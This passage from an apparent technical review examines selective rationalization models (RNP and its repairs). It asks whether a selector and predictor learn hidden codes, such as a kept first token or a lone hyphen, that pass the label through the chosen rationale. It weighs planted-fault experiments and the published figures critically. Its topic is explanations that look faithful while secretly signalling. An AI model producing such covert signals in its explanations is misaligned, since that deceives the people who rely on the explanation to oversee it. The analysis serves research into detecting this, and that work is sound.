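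**The two percentages may also come from different mixtures of positive and negative reviews.** The paper does not say which reviews the 75.5% refers to. The final accuracy is for the test set, which is presumably the set of marked reviews, since the paper lists only training, development and marked reviews. The hotel accuracies support this, because they are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they must be with 200 marked reviews. For palate, the final accuracy would then depend almost entirely on positive reviews, and a classifier that always answered "positive" would score 97.5%.

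That undermines a direct comparison. A hypothetical selector that keeps the first token in 88.2% of positive reviews and drops it in 62.8% of negative ones would match the label 75.5% of the time on balanced data. On 785 positive and 20 negative reviews, it would match 87.6% of the time, exactly the final accuracy in the table, with no improvement in the code and no help from other words. The example is contrived to fit, but it shows that the rise from 75.5% to 87.6% doesn't prove the code got better. If the 75.5% comes from the development set instead, it is hard to interpret, because 6,740 of those 8,740 reviews are positive and a selector that kept every first token would score 77.1% without signalling anything.

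Liu and colleagues write that the predictor "may overfit to this positional bias", but they do not measure how much it did. Two simple measurements would have helped: how often the first-token decision matched the label in each class after joint training, and how often switching the first token on or off in the finished model changed the prediction.

The collapse in F1 does not depend on any of this. The model without skew found most of the palate words, while the strongly skewed models did not, although they trained on the same reviews with the same objective. The test is therefore good evidence that a bad start of this kind can survive joint training, but weaker evidence that the surviving rule is the planted one.

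### How far the result extends

The main limitation is that the experimenters introduced the fault deliberately. Ordinary training does not begin by teaching the selector to report the label through the first token, so the test measures whether RNP recovers from this code but not how often RNP would develop it without that step. Such faults may also arise on their own, since *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that degeneration occurred in most cases without being planted and tended to be positional.

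The test also covers only small recurrent networks and one aspect of one dataset, chosen for its difficulty. A large pretrained transformer might do better or worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, suspect it would do worse, because a powerful model can pick up very small irregularities in the rationales. They suggest this may be why several rationale models do badly with BERT, but they did not run the skewed-selector test with BERT.

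The same paper describes the test again and prints a table with the same four settings, but only the figures for the newly proposed model are new. The RNP half matches the one in *FR* in every digit, including a misprint that labels the precision column "R". The table therefore doesn't replicate the RNP results, which still come from one set of runs.

The test has seen modest use since, mostly by the group that designed it. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* uses it under the name "skewed explainer". In *MGR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) left it out and used only the older skewed-predictor test, which starts from a badly trained predictor instead.

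The closest thing to an outside check is a skew experiment in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024), which tested four repaired models, including FR, on a synthetic dataset and on hate speech. On the synthetic data, classification F1 was around 99%, while the F1 of the selected tokens was between 41% and 65%. This combination of near-perfect labels and mediocre rationales is familiar, but the experiment cannot confirm the 8.8% because it used different data and did not include plain RNP. An independent rerun of RNP on the original reviews, with several random starts and accuracy reported for each class, would take little compute by present standards and would remove most of the doubts about these figures.

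## Why does joint training not correct the shortcut?

After Liu and colleagues introduced the first-token code, both networks continued training on real labels. The palate words were still in the text, but the selector did not return to them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* attributes failures of this kind to interlocking, in which each network adapts to the other's flawed behavior and then neither can lower the loss by changing on its own.

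### Two sentences, two equilibria

Suppose a review consists of two sentences, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the selector must keep exactly one. $X_1$ predicts the label better, but the selector happens to start by keeping only $X_2$, so the predictor trains only on $X_2$. If the selector then switches to $X_1$, the predictor performs badly because it has never trained on $X_1$. The loss goes up, so the selector returns to $X_2$, and the predictor trains further on the less informative sentence.

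The paper presents this as a game with invented payoffs. Each payoff is the negative of the loss and is the same for both networks because they share a loss.

| | Predictor fitted to $X_1$ | Predictor fitted to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps $X_1$ | −1 | −10 |
| Selector keeps $X_2$ | −20 | −2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination that neither player can improve by changing alone. The top left and bottom right cells are both Nash equilibria. From −2, changing only the selector leads to −10, and changing only the predictor leads to −20. Changing both at once would lead to −1, but gradient training computes each network's update as if the other stayed fixed.

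Even a neutral start can go wrong in this game. If the selector keeps $X_1$ in a share $p$ of the reviews, a predictor fitted to $X_1$ has an average loss of $20 - 19p$, and one fitted to $X_2$ has $2 + 8p$. The predictor does better by specialising in $X_1$ only if $p$ is above two thirds, so a selector that chooses at random pushes it towards the worse sentence. (The two thirds comes from the invented numbers and has no wider meaning.)

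Unlike in this example, a selector that uses the first-token code can keep the first token and a good phrase together. But as long as the predictor depends on the first slot and little else, adding a palate phrase hardly lowers the loss, while dropping the first token from a positive review raises it sharply. Joint training therefore reinforces the code and puts little pressure on the selector to choose better words.

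### Why the loss can have traps at its corners

The same paper proves a theorem about the shape of the loss. Let $\pi_i(X)$ be the probability that the selector keeps sentence $i$. For a fixed predictor with parameters $\theta$, the expected loss is

$$L(\pi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \pi_i(X)\, \ell\big(Y, f_\theta(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $f_\theta(X_i)$ the prediction from sentence $i$ alone. This is linear in the selection probabilities. Now let the predictor adapt fully to each selection policy and write $L^*(\pi) = \min_\theta L(\pi, \theta)$. The theorem states that $L^*$ is concave in $\pi$, because a minimum over linear functions always is. To see it directly, mix two policies in shares $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $\theta$ be the best predictor for the mixture:

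$$L^*\big(\beta\pi' + (1-\beta)\pi''\big) = \beta L(\pi', \theta) + (1-\beta) L(\pi'', \theta) \ge \beta L^*(\pi') + (1-\beta) L^*(\pi'')$$

On the left, one predictor has to serve both policies. On the right, each policy has its own specialist, which can only do better.

With the two predictors in the payoff table, $L^*$ is the smaller of $20 - 19p$ and $2 + 8p$. It is 2 when the selector always keeps $X_2$ ($p = 0$), rises to about 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, and falls to 1 when the selector always keeps $X_1$ ($p = 1$). Training that takes only small steps that lower $L^*$ cannot leave $p = 0$, because $L^*$ has to rise before it can fall to 1.

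Concavity makes such traps possible but does not guarantee them. If the predictor fitted to $X_2$ had a loss of 1.5 on $X_1$ instead of 10, the loss would fall from the first step and the selector would escape the trap. Whether a trap forms depends on how badly the predictor handles text it has rarely seen. The theorem also applies to the selection probabilities, not the weights of the network that produces them, and it assumes that the predictor adapts completely before the selector changes, whereas real training updates the two together.

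RNP draws the mask entry of each token independently, so its loss is not linear in all the keep probabilities at once. It is still linear in the probabilities for any one token while the others stay fixed, which is enough to apply the argument to the first-token code. Take balanced classes and a predictor that uses only the first-token decision, which matches the label in a share $a$ of the reviews, equally often in both classes. After the predictor adapts,

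$$L^* = -a \ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

This curve peaks at 0.69 when $a = 0.5$ and falls to zero on both sides, because the reverse code works just as well. Its slope is zero at the peak, but the loss falls at a rate of 0.54 per unit of agreement at 63.1% agreement and 1.13 at 75.5%. The stronger the code already is, the more strongly training reinforces it. To get rid of the code, the selector would have to raise the loss back towards 0.69, unless the predictor had meanwhile learned to use other tokens.

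### Planting a bad selection in two other ways

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* tests the idea on beer reviews with a version of RNP that keeps one whole sentence.

The skewed-predictor test deliberately biases the predictor before joint training. It trains the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each review. That sentence contains the marked rationale in only 0.5% of the test reviews for aroma and 0.2% for palate. The predictor then trains jointly with a new selector that reads the full text.

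The second test leaves both networks alone and changes the reviews instead. The experimenters put a comma or a full stop in front of the first sentence, in such a way that the mark matches the label with probability $\alpha$. The formula in the paper must contain a misprint, since it gives the comma the same probability in both classes, and two different values for that probability. The intended version is presumably

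$$p(\text{comma} \mid Y{=}1) = p(\text{full stop} \mid Y{=}0) = \alpha, \qquad p(\text{full stop} \mid Y{=}1) = p(\text{comma} \mid Y{=}0) = 1-\alpha$$

This agrees with a figure caption that describes the two marks as highly correlated with the positive and the negative class. The values of $\alpha$ are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, all below the accuracy a predictor can reach with the true rationales.

| RNP setting | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: F1 | Aroma: first sentence kept | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 | Palate: first sentence kept |
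|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 84.2% | 65.9% | – | 83.8% | 51.0% | – |
| Predictor pretrained, 10 epochs | 82.6% | 61.5% | 14.5% | 77.3% | 5.5% | 63.9% |
| Predictor pretrained, 15 epochs | 80.4% | 49.3% | 31.2% | 77.1% | 1.3% | 83.1% |
| Predictor pretrained, 20 epochs | 76.8% | 11.0% | 80.5% | 75.6% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Punctuation, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 84.7% | 63.4% | 12.6% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 24.3% |
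| Punctuation, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 84.4% | 52.3% | 25.3% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Punctuation, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 83.3% | 3.4% | 99.9% | 82.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% |

(Several F1 values are lower than both the precision and the recall in the same row of the paper, so they are probably averages over single reviews. They are not directly comparable with the F1 scores from *FR*.)

The pretrained predictor gives the clearer case of interlocking. On palate, the rationales got worse and accuracy fell by eight points, yet the selector and predictor stayed interlocked even though they did worse at the classification they were trained for. The punctuation results change suddenly. On aroma, the selector kept the first sentence in a quarter of the reviews at $\alpha = 0.75$ and in nearly all of them at 0.8. A concave loss would produce jumps like this because it drives the selector towards one extreme or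 the other.

Some doubts remain about both tests. The most extreme palate setting may involve a second problem. In a control run, the selector learned from a predictor that weighted all the sentences softly. In theory this setup should not interlock, but the selector still failed, with an F1 of 2.2%. The experimenters suspect that the pretrained predictor had saturated, meaning its outputs had become so extreme that almost no gradient got through.

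The accuracies in the punctuation test are odd too. The figures in the table come from test reviews without the added marks. With the marks, palate accuracy at $\alpha = 0.8$ was 81.9% instead of 82.0%. A predictor that relied on the marks should have been noticeably less accurate without them. Perhaps the accuracies and F1 scores come from different reviews, but this isn't stated in the paper.

In both tests, the predictor reads the first sentence as text. That sentence contains real words and, in the second test, a real clue, and neither test involves a code in the mask. The results therefore support interlocking as a general account of why RNP keeps a poor selection, but they don't show whether the predictor can read positions.

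### A predictor that learns too fast

Interlocking occurs only if the predictor fits whatever tokens the selector happens to select first. RNP makes this likely because the predictor's task is much easier than the selector's. The predictor learns directly from the correct label at every step, while the selector depends on feedback from a predictor that is still learning.

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues trained RNP on the aroma reviews with different learning rates for the two networks (the learning rate sets the size of each update). The rationales were usually better when the predictor had the lower rate, and were best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's. The sentence-selection tests seem to have given the predictor the higher rate. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives a general learning rate of 0.001 and a rate of 0.0001 for the policy-gradient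 update, which trains the selector. A lower rate for the predictor might have made those RNP results less dramatic.

*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned the observation into a method, DR, and gave a theoretical argument for it. The argument uses the predictor's Lipschitz constant $L_c$, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. When $L_c$ is large, a tiny difference in the input can cause a large change in the output.

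Take a negative review with rationale $Z_i$ and a positive one with rationale $Z_j$. Let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the distances between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers, 0 and 1. The two outputs then differ by $1 - \epsilon_i - \epsilon_j$, and the definition of $L_c$ gives

$$d(Z_i, Z_j) \ge \frac{1 - \epsilon_i - \epsilon_j}{L_c}$$

where $d$ is a distance between rationales. If both errors are 0.1, a predictor with $L_c = 2$ needs rationales at least 0.4 apart, whereas one with $L_c = 20$ can manage with 0.04. A gentle predictor can only be right if the selector supplies rationales that differ clearly between the classes. In the hotel reviews, the passages that people had marked in positive and negative reviews were indeed much further apart on average than randomly chosen ones.

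According to the paper's theorem, if the predictor is right and $L_c$ is small enough, both rationales are probably informative. The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that rationales beyond a certain distance from each other are very likely to be informative. This assumption suits the first-token code reasonably well. The positive and negative versions of the six-token rationale differ by a single embedding, so a predictor that flips its answer between them has to be steep. The assumption suits other codes less well. For example, a selector could keep colour words for one class and words about the bottle for the other, which would put the rationales far apart without giving a reason for either label.

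The link to learning rates comes from rearranging the inequality:

$$\epsilon_i + \epsilon_j \ge 1 - d(Z_i, Z_j)\, L_c$$

Both errors can become small only if the product of distance and steepness grows. The selector can increase the distance and the predictor can increase the steepness, so slowing down the predictor should make more of the growth come from the selector. This is a heuristic. In an early version of the paper, Liu and colleagues made the stronger claim that the product cannot exceed 1, which would mean that growth in one factor limits growth in the other. The inequality does not imply this limit, and the later version omits the claim.

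Spectral normalisation is a more direct check because it limits how far a layer can stretch its input. Applying it to the predictor's last layer raised RNP's F1 by 2.4 to 3.6 points on the three beer aspects and lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 points. These F1 gains are small compared with the differences between runs of RNP. *FR* reports 58.1% for ordinary RNP on aroma, while the 2023 paper, from the same group, reports 64.9%.

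The learning rates have a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained RNP with five ratios between the two rates and five selector rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Averaging their F1 scores over the selector rates gives:

| Predictor's rate relative to the selector's | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 76.6% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| 1/10 | 76.4% | 74.2% | 63.4% |
| 1/5 | 74.6% | 72.1% | 63.2% |
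| 1 | 69.7% | 54.4% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

With a predictor five times faster than the selector, three of the five palate runs ended with an F1 between 9% and 14%, about as low as after the strongest planted skew. The paper's claim that a slower predictor always gives much better rationales is slightly overstated, because the advantage disappears in the appearance runs at the highest selector rate. The exact ratio of predictor speed to selector speed matters little as long as it is well below one.

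DR sets the ratio to the share of tokens kept, so when the selector keeps 13% of the text, the predictor's learning rate is 13% of the selector's. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that sees only part of the text should draw conclusions more cautiously, but they concede that they have no rigorous derivation. DR still did well on the planted faults. After the strongest skewed-selector pretraining, it reached an F1 of 59.7%, compared with 8.8% for RNP. In the skewed-predictor test on palate, DR's F1 was 61.0% after 20 epochs, compared with 0.6% for RNP. This second comparison is rough because the RNP figure comes from the sentence-selection experiments, which used a different amount of training data.

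### A local trap or an equally good solution

Interlocking keeps the two networks in a solution that is worse than another they could reach. In the payoff table, their loss is 2 when it could be 1, and an optimiser that could change both networks at once would find the better solution. A code in the mask, however, need not have a higher loss than the alternatives.

A positional code can pass on a prediction based on the whole review, which is often more accurate than one based on a short phrase. Suppose the full text supports 90% accuracy and the best short phrase 85%, with the same confidence in every prediction. Sending the predicted label through the code then gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.33, while showing the phrase gives 0.42. The code would therefore be the better equilibrium in a payoff table, and a perfect optimiser would choose it.

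The literature often conflates the two cases, sometimes when discussing the same example. *FR* uses the negative aroma review from which RNP kept only a dash to illustrate interlocking. In its account, the selector picks dashes at random early on, the predictor overfits to them, and training then does not push the selector away from them. Liu and colleagues give a different explanation in a footnote to *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*. There, the selector has already learned the class and keeps a dash in every negative review and in no positive one. In the first explanation, the selector has made a poor choice, and a better one would help both networks. In the second, the dash reliably signals the class, so selecting other tokens would not help the predictor.

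Joint training can probably turn a bad solution into one with a lower loss while keeping the shortcut. If the selector happens to prefer dashes in negative reviews, the dashes are at first a weak code for the label, and the selector and classifier are stuck in a bad solution. But the selector reads the whole review and keeps learning, so it can improve the code until the loss is no longer high.

The planted experiments fit this division only loosely. Pretraining the predictor on first sentences lowered RNP's accuracy on palate by eight points, as expected if the shortcut is a trap. The strongest first-token skew lowered RNP's accuracy by only about two points. DR found far better rationales from a similar start, yet its accuracy was 81.8%, almost six points below RNP's. This may mean that the solution without the shortcut had no advantage in loss. Accuracy is a poor guide to loss here, though,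 because nearly all the marked palate reviews are positive and ordinary RNP scored only 85.2% when the group reran it for the 2023 paper. Comparing the final training losses of the two solutions would settle the question, but the published tables don't include them.

A slower predictor does not change the loss, so every code remains as good a solution as before. It changes which solution training reaches from a given start, a problem Liu and colleagues call equilibrium selection. DR's results on the planted code suggest that this may be enough in practice. But if the selector still finds a reliable code, it will get no signal to abandon the code, however well the optimiser works. The code becomes a worse solution only if the training objective changes or the predictor cannot read it.

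## Does the shortcut arise when nobody plants it?

Nothing in RNP's objective prevents ordinary training from producing a code in the mask, because such a code can be as good a solution as selecting relevant tokens. The evidence on how often this happens is thinner than the literature tends to suggest. Much of it is high accuracy combined with low rationale F1, which could come from a positional code, a code in the words, or a selector that picks weak evidence from which the predictor predicts as well as it can.

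*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* describes the degeneration in its ordinary training runs as mostly positional. The other findings are less specific.

### Colour words and a lone hyphen

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that RNP kept colour words from sentences about a beer's appearance. The conditions favoured a code, because training penalised the selector for keeping more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. One positive review praises a huge tan head of foam and the thick lacing it leaves on the glass, but RNP kept "dark-brown/black color" instead. A repaired model, with a second predictor that reads the dropped words, kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

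If RNP did use a code here, it was probably carried by which words were selected rather than by their positions. Most of these descriptions begin with the colour, so a selector that keeps colour words keeps roughly the same positions in both classes, and those positions reveal little about the label. Even the code in words is an inference, because the paper calls the colour words "a clue of degeneration" but does not list which colours went with which label.

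RNP's accuracy of 76.4% and the repaired model's 80.4% are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the share of positive reviews. In this one experiment, every rating above 0.5 counted as positive, and the classes weren't balanced. If around three quarters of the reviews were positive, a model that always predicted "positive" would have done about as well as RNP.

The lone hyphen looks more like a code, because a hyphen is not even weak evidence of sentiment. The review says of the smell that "stale cereal grains dominate", and RNP kept only a hyphen and correctly predicted the negative label. Reviewers often use hyphens to separate an aspect's initial from the comment on it, as in "s -" for smell. The positive review from which another RNP model kept only a full stop contains five such hyphens, so they are not unique to negative reviews. If hyphens predicted the label, the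 selector's choices must have made them predictive.

However, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* labels the hyphen example "cherry-picked" and does not report how often this model kept hyphens in each class. One correct prediction from one hyphen is also weak evidence by itself, since a predictor with no useful input would be right about half the time on balanced data.

A third case appears to be an illustration that was later reported as an observation. According to Storek and colleagues, a selector that received a predicted label as an additional input learned to signal positive reviews with a full stop and negative ones with a comma. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, where the experiment comes from, mentions this scheme only as an example of what the two networks could do. The one rationale it prints from such a model contains a full stop, but the review is negative. Precision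 did drop with that selector.

Some of the bad rationales in the same paper can be explained without a code. On a task with 19 labels for the relation between two marked words in a sentence, RNP kept "viruses, only four have caused" but left out the second marked word, "infections", so the evidence was incomplete. According to the paper, visible degeneration should be rare with so many labels, because they give the selector more informative feedback.

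### What happens with BERT

So far, BERT has usually selected worse words than a small recurrent network, even though it was pretrained on large amounts of text. Liu and colleagues trained RNP on the beer appearance reviews with BERT in both roles. The model labelled 92.1% of reviews correctly, but its rationale F1 was 20.5%, compared with about 72% for RNP with a GRU.

A random selection of the same length would score about 17%. Of the tokens the selector kept, 22.1% were marked, compared with 18.5% of all tokens, so it had learned almost nothing about where reviewers discuss appearance. The figure may even be too high, because Liu and colleagues reported results for their reimplemented baselines from the point in training with the best F1 on the test set.

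The predictor may have reached 92.1% accuracy by using a good code or by leaning towards the positive label. If the accuracy is for the marked reviews, as it seems to be in this group's papers, a constant answer of "positive" would score 98.6%, because 923 of the 936 reviews are positive. Accuracy on a balanced set of held-out reviews would have been better evidence.

Other runs with BERT are less extreme. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues list results for RNP with BERT that they took from another group's paper. Here they are next to their own results with a GRU, with about 10% of the tokens kept in both cases:

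| Aspect | Tokens marked | GRU: precision | GRU: F1 | BERT: precision | BERT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 18.5% | 69.3% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Aroma | 15.6% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 44.2% | 27.6% |
| Palate | 12.4% | 68.6% | 58.7% | 25.1% | 22.8% |

BERT's precision is at least twice the share of marked tokens on every aspect, so these selectors favored the right passages, though much less reliably than the GRU. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the penalty on fragments seems to have been switched off for the BERT runs. That makes scattered selections more likely, and they score badly against annotations that cover whole sentences. I would count these runs as poor rationales, with no particular sign of a code.

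There are still reasons to expect pretrained models to develop codes. Storek and colleagues argue that maximising mutual information doesn't prevent degeneration when both networks share biases from pretraining, or when they are powerful enough to develop a common encoding. As training continues, the selector can learn to exploit weaknesses of the predictor that a person would never notice. These arguments concern only what can happen, and the BERT results above do not test them.

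### Do BERT's tokens become too similar?

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the cause of BERT's bad rationales and separated two problems. They use "degeneration" for cases where the selector keeps real but wrong phrases, such as comments on the taste when the label is about the smell. When the selector keeps meaningless tokens and the prediction is still correct, they call it "failure", which is closer to the usual meaning of degeneration.

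To measure failure, they trained RNP with BERT on the aroma reviews, with about 20% of the tokens kept. They counted a test review as a failure if the prediction was correct, the rationale's overlap with the human marks was at most $\theta_1$, and punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions made up at least $\theta_2$ of the rationale. The paper describes the overlap as the share of correct tokens in the rationale, but the formula divides by the number of marked tokens, which makes it recall.

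| Overlap with human marks | At least 30% meaningless tokens | At least 40% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% | 47.7% of reviews | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| At most 30% | 69.8% of reviews | 44.9% | 17.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report that the rate was much lower with a GRU. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how often such rationales occur without planting, but the lower thresholds are too lenient because these tokens are common in ordinary English. They make up at least six of the 16 tokens (38%) in the first sentence of a review that Yuan and colleagues print, so a sensible phrase can pass the 30% threshold. The rate falls to between 12% and 18% at the higher thresholds in the columns on the right, which are more informative.

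The measure also doesn't distinguish a code from a lucky guess, because it doesn't record whether the same meaningless tokens recur with the same label or where in the review they appeared. The model's accuracy was 82%, so it usually predicted correctly whatever tokens the selector kept.

Their diagnosis is that BERT's tokens become too similar. Each layer of a transformer mixes information from the other tokens into every token, so after 12 layers the vectors for "stale" and for the comma next to it may both describe mostly the whole review. The selector then has trouble telling them apart, picks meaningless tokens early in training, and the predictor overfits to those. To measure similarity, they take the matrix $H$ of token vectors in a layer, subtract the mean vector to get $H'$, and add up the variances over all dimensions:

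$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1} H'^{\top} H'$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and a small value means that the vectors lie close together. In BERT and two related models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the value was much smaller in the last layer than in earlier layers. The attention weights of different tokens also became more similar towards the last layer.

The trace alone is weak evidence because it depends on the scale of the vectors. Halving every number in a layer would divide the trace by four without making any two tokens harder to distinguish. The converging attention weights are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

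Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained BERT and GRU classifiers on the appearance labels and tested them on aroma and palate. The two classifiers scored the same on appearance, but BERT did better on the other two aspects. They interpret this as a stronger spurious correlation between the aspects. But in their example, the BERT classifier labels a single review's appearance positive and its aroma and palate negative. One classifier can only do that if it received the passages about each aspect separately. In that case, the result may just mean that BERT is better at recognising praise and criticism in general.

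Similar token vectors make a code easier to build, since every token's vector then contains an estimate of the label and the selector could use any position to pass it on. But even if the diagnosis is right, the similarity doesn't imply a code, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test for one.

### A selector in the middle layers

Their remedy, PLMR, moves the selection out of the last layer by splitting one pretrained model into a selector (the lower layers) and a predictor (the upper layers). In the main experiments with BERT, the first seven of the 12 layers form the selector. Each of the last two selector layers predicts which tokens to drop, and dropped tokens stay dropped. The tokens left after the second pruning are the rationale. During training, the predictor also receives the full text, and an extra loss term compares its loss on the rationale with its loss on the full text.

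Yuan and colleagues compare PLMR with earlier methods on short beer reviews (up to 120 tokens) from the original dataset, in which the aspects are correlated. All the models use BERT and keep about 10% of the tokens.

| Rationale F1 | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2% | 32.0% | 29.7% |
| Best earlier method | 39.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0% | 59.5% | 47.1% |
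| PLMR | 56.8% | 64.0% | 50.2% |

Most of the gain remains without the full-text terms, so it comes mainly from where the selection takes place. Moving the boundary supports this. Averaged over five random seeds, F1 was highest with seven selector layers and lower with more or fewer. The result also carries over to other models. On appearance, with about 20% of the tokens kept, six pretrained models of two sizes all scored between 87% and 90%.

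It is unclear how much worse BERT was than a GRU to begin with. On the short aroma reviews, RNP scored 41.8% with a GRU and 32.0% with BERT. But on the longer correlated reviews, the paper reports that RNP with a GRU scored 23.6%, 37.6% and 24.0% on the three aspects, about the same as with BERT in the table above. RNP does badly on correlated data with either kind of network, most likely for the ordinary reason that words about the wrong aspect help to predict the label.

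A more serious concern is that information from dropped tokens may reach PLMR's predictor. The paper defines the rationale as the mask times the input text, but BERT's upper layers normally take the output of the layers below, and the paper's last pruning layer outputs masked hidden states. If the predictor receives those states, five layers have already mixed the whole review into every kept token. The vector for a kept comma could then carry the sentiment of a dropped sentence. The selector would not need a code in the mask, and the guarantee that dropped tokens cannot contribute would be lost. Rationale F1 would not reveal this, because it only measures whether the kept tokens are the ones people marked.

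### Correlations that the selector creates in clean data

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that RNP can in theory go wrong even when the data contains no misleading correlations, because the selector's own choices can tie a meaningless token to the label. They use Lei and colleagues' filtered beer reviews to test whether this happens in practice.

The first experiment removed the label from the selector's training, leaving only the penalty on length and fragments. The selector therefore learned to keep about 10% of the text regardless of content. A predictor trained on these selections from the aroma reviews reached about 95% accuracy on the training set, close to that of a classifier given the full text. When Liu and colleagues fed the same selections to the full-text classifier, it reached only about 58%. They conclude that the selections contained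 very little sentiment and that the first predictor must have learned from trivial patterns.

I don't think this shows a correlation created by the selector. A selector that gets no information about the labels should not treat the two classes differently. If it did so by accident, the same rule would treat them differently in new reviews, and the predictor should do well on the validation set. The predictor did not do well there, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, because a selection of about 14 words from a 144-token review is nearly unique to that review. The 58% probably also understates the sentiment in the selections, because the full-text classifier had never trained on such fragments. On the appearance reviews in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%.

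The experiment still matters because it shows how easily a predictor fits noise. In joint training, the selector would learn from such a predictor, and an accidental preference for some token could then grow into a real code.

The second experiment is an attack. Liu and colleagues add another selector, the attacker, which chooses tokens so that the same predictor gives the wrong label:

$$\min_{\theta_a} H\big(1 - Y,\ \mathrm{pred}(M_a \odot X)\big)$$

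$M_a$ is the attacker's mask and $\theta_a$ its parameters. The predictor stays fixed while the attacker learns. If the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review to get a positive prediction. The attack should be harder if the predictor relies on praise, since the attacker should have trouble finding any in a negative review. A first-token code would be just as easy to attack as the full stop, because the attacker can choose whether to keep the first token.

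The attack succeeded very often against plain RNP on all three beer aspects. This is better evidence than the lone punctuation marks because it covers whole test sets, but it overcounts the use of codes. A reviewer who dislikes a beer's smell may love its colour, and the attacker can select that praise. The attacker also works without the penalty on fragments, so it can combine scattered words into input unlike anything the predictor saw in training, and neural networks often give confident wrong answers to unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues don't break down the successful attacks by token type or position, so we can't tell how many exploited a code.

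### Training against the attacker

The remedy, called A2I, trains the predictor to output 50/50 on the attacker's selections while it continues to learn the correct labels from the ordinary rationales. Training alternates between the attacker and the original pair.

An obvious worry is that the attacker will pick real praise from mixed reviews and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues answer with a short calculation. Suppose the selector keeps a certain phrase in a share $P_1$ of the positive reviews, the attacker keeps it in a share $P_2$ of the negative ones, and the predictor gives the phrase a probability $q$ of being positive. The loss is

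$$-P_1 \ln q - \frac{P_2}{2}\big[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\big]$$

and its minimum lies at

$$q = 1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

Praise should be at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so $P_1 \ge P_2$. Then $q$ is at least 0.75, and the predictor still classifies the phrase as positive.

The same formula is less reassuring for a full stop or a kept first token, though. If the selector uses the code in every positive review and the attacker copies it in every negative one, $q$ is again 0.75. The predictor still relies on the code, but with less confidence, and its loss on a positive review is 0.29. A phrase of praise that the attacker never finds in a negative review allows $q = 1$ and a loss of zero. So A2I doesn't rule out a code, but unlike plain RNP, it lets the selector reduce the loss by switching from the code to such a phrase.

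In practice the attack's success rate dropped to around 50% with A2I. A predictor that still followed a code with $q = 0.75$ would have fallen for every attack, so training seems to have gone further than this worst case. The rationales improved as well. These are the F1 scores for RNP without and with A2I:

| Reviews | About 10% kept | About 20% kept | About 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8% → 57.8% | 72.1% → 76.2% | 65.7% → 73.3% |
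| Beer, aroma | 63.7% → 66.6% | 49.8% → 54.5% | 52.0% → 57.0% |
| Beer, palate | 58.7% → 62.0% | 58.8% → 59.7% | 41.5% → 43.7% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1% → 51.7% | – | – |
| Hotel, service | 33.5% → 47.1% | – | – |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6% → 36.4% | – | – |

Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all of these, and several of the gains are smaller than the differences between reruns of RNP in other papers. But all 12 changes go in the same direction, and accuracy on the beer reviews rose or stayed level in every setting. When they added A2I to their earlier FR model with BERT, F1 increased from 26.4% to 33.6% on appearance, from 34.8% to 40.5% on aroma and from 30.9% to 33.3% on palate, but these scores are still far below the GRU's.

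F1 rose by more than ten points only on Hotel service. If hidden codes were the main reason for RNP's bad rationales, a remedy that brings attacks down to chance should have produced larger gains in most cases. The moderate gains elsewhere suggest that codes, where they existed, accounted for only part of the problem.

The paper also tests a large language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the labels, the model reached an F1 of 60.2%, 59.8% and 50.4% on the three beer aspects. With two worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored only 15.7% to 20.6%. This comparison has no bearing on positional codes, because Llama read the whole review and wrote out a label and a quotation, with no mask and no second network to read one. The scores measure only agreement with the human marks.

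### Where plain RNP selects the right words

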